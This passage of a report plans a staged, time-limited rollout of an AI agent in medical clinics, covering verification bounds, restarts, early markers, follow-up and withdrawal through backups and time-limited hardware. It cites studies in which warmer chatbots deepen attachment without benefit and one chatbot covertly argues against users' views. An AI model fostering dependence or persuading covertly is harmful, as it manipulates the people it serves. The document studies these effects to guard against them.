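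Developers can also repeat a test thousands of times at little cost. This still misses many slow harms, just as adding patients to a one-year trial does not reveal harms that take longer than a year to appear. If the delay comes from the AI system itself, however, developers can shorten it by running the system faster than in normal use. Suppose an agent takes one step an hour in normal use and becomes unreliable after 10,000 steps. Its customers would not see the failure for nearly 14 months, but a test that ran one step per second would reach it in under three hours, if the simulated work was realistic enough. A faster test cannot shorten the delay if the harm develops in people, such as a depression that takes a year of conversations to set in.

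## Planning a staged deployment for a system verified over a short horizon

Suppose a company has built an AI agent that books appointments, orders supplies and updates patient records at medical clinics. The company has verified that, in runs of up to 30 days, the chance of a harm named in its safety specification is at most 0.1% per run. It wants to sell the agent to 3,000 clinics, which would use it for years. It proposes to start with 300 clinics and expand to all 3,000 if nothing goes wrong in the first 12 months.

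The next table gives a plan for this in nine steps, with a sign that each step is failing.

| Step | Choice in the example | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State what the verification covers | Named harms, in runs of up to 30 days | A harm that nobody had named |
| 2. Choose the unit of exposure | Clinics, with a daily limit on the agent's actions | More patients affected at the same number of clinics |
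| 3. Choose a first group and a cap | 300 clinics, drawn by lottery from 600 volunteers | Later clinics differ from the first 300 |
| 4. Limit running time | A restart every 30 days, and no later clinic overtakes the first 300 | An agent still working on day 31 |
| 5. Pick early markers | Errors in records; staff performance on days without the agent | Harm at clinics where the markers looked good |
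| 6. Follow everyone | All 600 clinics for three years, including any that drop the agent | Clinics that stop sending data |
| 7. Fix criteria for widening | No serious harm in 12 months | New criteria after the results are in |
| 8. Let permission lapse | Expiry every 12 months | Renewal without new evidence |
| 9. Prepare withdrawal | One day a quarter without the agent | A clinic that cannot cope on that day |

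### What the 30-day figure covers

The 0.1% figure applies only to the harms in the specification, for 30 days, under certain assumptions about the clinic. If the specification covers deleted records and cancelled urgent appointments, for instance, the figure does not cover patients who stop coming because they dislike dealing with the agent. The company should write down the harms, the period and the assumptions before it installs anything.

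By the rule of three, the company would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to support the figure by testing alone. That would take almost 250 years at one clinic, or ten months at 300. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that test results are a poor basis for guarantees over long periods, because the situations a system meets change over time, and the system itself causes some of the change. A self-driving car might cover a million miles safely, but other drivers may then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. Similarly, clinic staff who come to trust the agent may stop checking its orders, which would make the twelfth month more dangerous than the first even if the agent had not changed.

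A guarantee based on a world model can fail too, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that the operator can watch for signs that the model is wrong and disable the system if any appear. They also point out that a shorter run is easier to verify, so a company that cannot verify a system for a whole year may still be able to verify it for 30 days.

The company also needs a way to find harms it has not thought of. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) provide a long catalogue of known dangers that developers can use as a checklist. They warn that the catalogue is incomplete and say the search for risks should continue after a product goes on sale.

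### Whom to count and how far to widen

If each clinic has 5,000 patients, the first 300 expose 1.5 million people to the agent, so the company should also limit how many orders and record changes the agent can make in a day.

The company could begin by letting the agent draft orders for staff to approve. This is safer, but a year of drafting provides little evidence about what happens when the agent places orders by itself. If the company later lets it do so, it should treat the change as a new exposure and restart the 12 months with a small group.

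If none of the first 300 clinics suffers a serious harm in 12 months, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 1%, or about 30 harmed clinics among 3,000. The bound covers only harms visible by month 12, so the risk from month 13 onward is still unknown.

A company that would accept no more than ten harmed clinics should expand to 1,000 first, although this delays the expansion to 3,000 by a year. If all 1,000 complete a year without harm, the upper bound on the harm rate falls to 0.3%, and expanding to 3,000 then risks harming up to nine.

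These bounds assume that each clinic is a separate test. Suppose the 300 clinics belong to ten chains, and the harm depends on how each chain sets up the agent. The company has then tested only ten set-ups, and up to 26% of all set-ups could be harmful.

Whether 30 harmed clinics would be acceptable is partly a moral judgement, according to Gipiškis and colleagues, and a company's safety engineers and managers should not make it alone. Established industries can often look up an acceptable level of risk in a technical standard, but developers of general-purpose AI usually cannot. Whoever decides should do so before the first clinic starts using the system.

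### Keeping the first clinics ahead

The company could limit running time by letting no later clinic use the agent for longer than researchers have observed it at the first 300 clinics. As long as the first clinics keep using the agent, later clinics stay within this limit automatically because they started later. If the company switches off the agent at the first clinics when their one-year study ends, the rule limits later clinics to one year of use.

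Suppose 2,700 more clinics start in month 12. Harm appears in 2% of clinics 18 months after they start using the agent, and the company needs another three months to recognise the problem and halt. The number of clinics harmed depends on whether the harm requires 18 months of use or is caused in the first month but takes 18 months to appear.

| Cause of the harm | Plan | Clinics harmed |
|---|---|---|
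| 18 months of use | All 3,000 start together | 60 |
| 18 months of use | 300 start a year early and continue | 6 |
| 18 months of use | 300 start a year early but stop after 12 months, and the rest continue | 54 |
| The first month of use | 300 start a year early and continue | 60 |

In the second row, the company halts the agent in month 21, when the later clinics have used it for only nine months. The head start has to be longer than the time needed to recognise the harm, but it can be much shorter than the latency. With a 12-month head start, the plan would work equally well against a harm that took five years of use to appear.

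The third row breaks the rule. If the company followed the rule, the later clinics would also have to stop after 12 months, and the agent would harm nobody.

The rule doesn't help in the last row, because all 3,000 clinics have completed the dangerous first month well before anybody sees a case. Only a lower cap on the number of clinics that start would help against this kind of harm, which resembles the joint tablet's.

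Months can also be the wrong measure. If the first clinics give the agent 1,000 tasks a month and a busy clinic that starts a year later gives it 5,000, the busy clinic catches up after three months, when each has reached 15,000 tasks. If the harm depends on the amount of work, the company should apply the rule to tasks as well as months. It must also give the first clinics each new version well before anyone else.

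### Restarting every 30 days

The company cannot verify a year-long run, but it can restart the agent every 30 days. The chance of at least one failure in a year is no more than the sum of the chances for each run, so twelve runs with a bound of 0.1% each give a yearly bound of 1.2%. Across 3,000 clinics, that allows an average of up to 36 failures a year.

This sum is valid even if failures in different runs are related, but the 0.1% bound has to hold for every run, whatever the earlier runs have done. If the company verified the agent for a clinic with accurate records, the bound may not apply to the twelfth run, which starts with records that eleven earlier runs have altered. If each run can read notes left by the previous one, the twelve runs may behave more like a single year-long run, which nobody has verified.

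Restarting helps with problems that build up inside the agent, such as losing track of an instruction it received weeks earlier, but it does not repair anything at the clinic. Suppose the agent enters one wrong allergy in each run, and the specification allows two. Every run passes, but after five years the clinic has 60 wrong entries, any of which could lead a doctor to prescribe a dangerous drug. To catch this, the company would need to compare records from many runs with what patients report.

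A restart also does not undo changes in people. In the experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 participants worked on arithmetic or reading comprehension. Those who had AI help for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost it did worse, and gave up more often, than those who had never had it.

Other experiments are more encouraging. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign that using AI on a task made people worse at answering follow-up questions without it, and less educated participants did slightly better. But those questions came immediately and concerned the same task. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several experiments with mixed results. In one, software engineers who learned a new programming tool with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards. In another, with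 211 people, access to AI raised unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked the AI to explain concepts benefited most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when access ended.

So clinic staff might lose skills or gain them, depending on how they use the agent. Even the one-week follow-up is far too short to predict their abilities after a year. The annual bound of 1.2% does not cover lost skills, or any other lasting effect on users, data or institutions, unless the specification includes that effect.

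The first 300 clinics partly fill this gap. If a year passes there without harm, we can bound the rate of any kind of harm that people would have noticed by then at about 1%, whether or not anyone had named it. Neither bound would cover a harm that nobody named and that takes more than a year to appear.

### Choosing early markers

The early movement of a joint implant can help predict whether it will loosen years later. Nobody has established a comparable marker for slow harm from an AI agent, so the company would have to try several and check later whether they predicted harm. Experiments on chatbot users suggest that users' first impressions would be a bad marker.

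Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave 2,028 British adults one of five versions of a chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and personal. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. In the first session, they rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

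But users became more attached as the chatbot's appeal faded. They reported increasing sadness at the end of their conversations, and it increased faster with the warmer versions. Much of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. The warmer versions also made users more eager to seek AI companionship in future, but did not improve their emotional or social health. For every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

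A company that judged the versions by first-session ratings would have chosen a warmer one. Repeated measures of attachment look more useful, but the study was too short to show whether they predict lasting harm.

A short test can also exaggerate a danger. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The single conversation shifted opinion by 21 percentage points, compared with 1 point for eight weeks of covert persuasion.

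Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force people into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right over eight weeks. If the covert effect kept growing at the same rate, it would reach six or seven points in a year, but we can't tell from the experiment whether it would keep growing, level off or fade.

For the clinics, reasonable markers would include the share of records with errors and how well staff cope on a day without the agent. The company should measure both repeatedly, since a good result in the first week may not last.

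### Following those who stay and those who leave

The four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT shows why a comparison group of non-users matters. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned participants to nine combinations of text or voice and type of conversation, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes, and by the end they were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Everybody in the trial used the chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the time of year, had caused either change.

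The trial did randomise the type of chatbot. With average use, people who spoke to a chatbot were less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed, but these advantages faded among heavier users, who may have differed from the start.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) measures the effect of removing AI assistants rather than introducing them. The researchers recruited 625 people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and blocked access for a randomly chosen group. People without access became less lonely and socialised more. The researchers surveyed participants again two weeks after the main study ended to see whether the changes lasted. This design is useful when nearly everyone already uses a product, but it cannot detect harm that remains after people stop.

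In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that this showed up four months later, so a four-week trial could have missed it. Chatbot use had no significant effect on a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, so at least part of the link runs from loneliness to chatbot use.

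In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and tried to reach them again about a year later. People who still used chatbots heavily had lower well-being, which was mostly explained by their spending less time with other people in person. The associations were small, and the study had no comparison group of people who had never used the service. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they could not establish which change came first. They also did not know whether Character.AI had changed its models in the meantime.

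Only 439 people, or 37%, answered the second survey. Many of the others could not be reached, since about 60% of the original group were no longer active on the website that had recruited them. Zhang and colleagues included 108 people who had stopped using chatbots. This matters because a study limited to current users would miss anyone who quit after a bad experience. But the heaviest users at the start were less likely to return, and the statistical corrections the researchers used for this cannot fully replace the missing answers.

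If the clinic study kept only 37% of its first group, the company would have results from 111 clinics instead of 300. The upper bound would rise from 1% to 2.7%, which allows for up to 81 harmed clinics among 3,000. Losing even a few clinics could be serious if they leave because of the harm. If 15 of the 300 drop the agent after serious problems and stop sending data, the true rate of harm is 5%, but the company records none. The company should require three years of data in its contracts and pay for it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that OpenAI and MIT paid each participant $100 for completing their trial.

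The 300 volunteer clinics that lost the lottery provide a comparison group if they agree to wait. The comparison is most useful for problems that clinics already have without the agent. Suppose 2% of clinics have a serious records failure in a normal year, and the agent doubles that risk. The company should expect about 12 failures among clinics with the agent and six among those without. Even if the agent had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in that direction more than one time in ten, so the trial might not show whether the agent raises the risk. The criterion of "no serious harm" makes sense only for harms that rarely happen without the agent. For common harms, the company needs to decide in advance how large a difference would stop the expansion.

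The comparison also ends once the waiting clinics get the agent. If the company expands to all 3,000 in month 12, it should leave the 300 waiting clinics until last, or recruit other clinics that do not want the agent, although those clinics may differ in other ways.

### Expiry and withdrawal

Suppose permission lapses every 12 months, and the agent has harmed no clinic by month 24. All 3,000 clinics have completed a year, so the upper bound for harms that appear within a year falls to 0.1%. But only the first 300 have completed two years, so the bound for harms that appear within two years is still 1%. Whoever decides on renewal should use the 1% bound, because the later clinics are about to begin their second year.

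When permission ends, the agent has to stop safely. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car. They propose a trustworthy backup system that can take over and bring the main system to a safe state. In their self-driving example, the backup has to meet fewer safety requirements and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. For the clinics, the backup could be a simple program that keeps existing appointments and reorders standard supplies.

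They also suggest hardware that is provably time-limited, or "mortal", and hardware with a remote switch. They expect such devices to be feasible sooner than guarantees about an AI system's general behaviour. With time-limited hardware, the agent would stop after 30 days even if the staff forgot to restart it or the agent malfunctioned. Staggering the expiry dates would keep a fault in the backup from affecting all 3,000 clinics on the same day.

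The staff must also be able to work without the agent. Working without it for one day every quarter tests this and provides one of the early markers. If a clinic takes twice as long to book appointments by hand as it did a year earlier, the company has found a slow harm and a problem with its withdrawal plan. A practice day takes some time, but that is better than discovering the problem during an emergency.

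Withdrawing a companion chatbot raises a different problem, because users may be attached to it. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) suggests that the effects may depend on the kind of disruption and how the company handles it. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their chatbot after a month, even though it took extra time. Unless the danger is urgent, a company should probably give users some notice.

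Finally, the company needs a record of everything the agent changed, stored where the agent cannot alter it, so that clinics can find and correct wrong entries years later.
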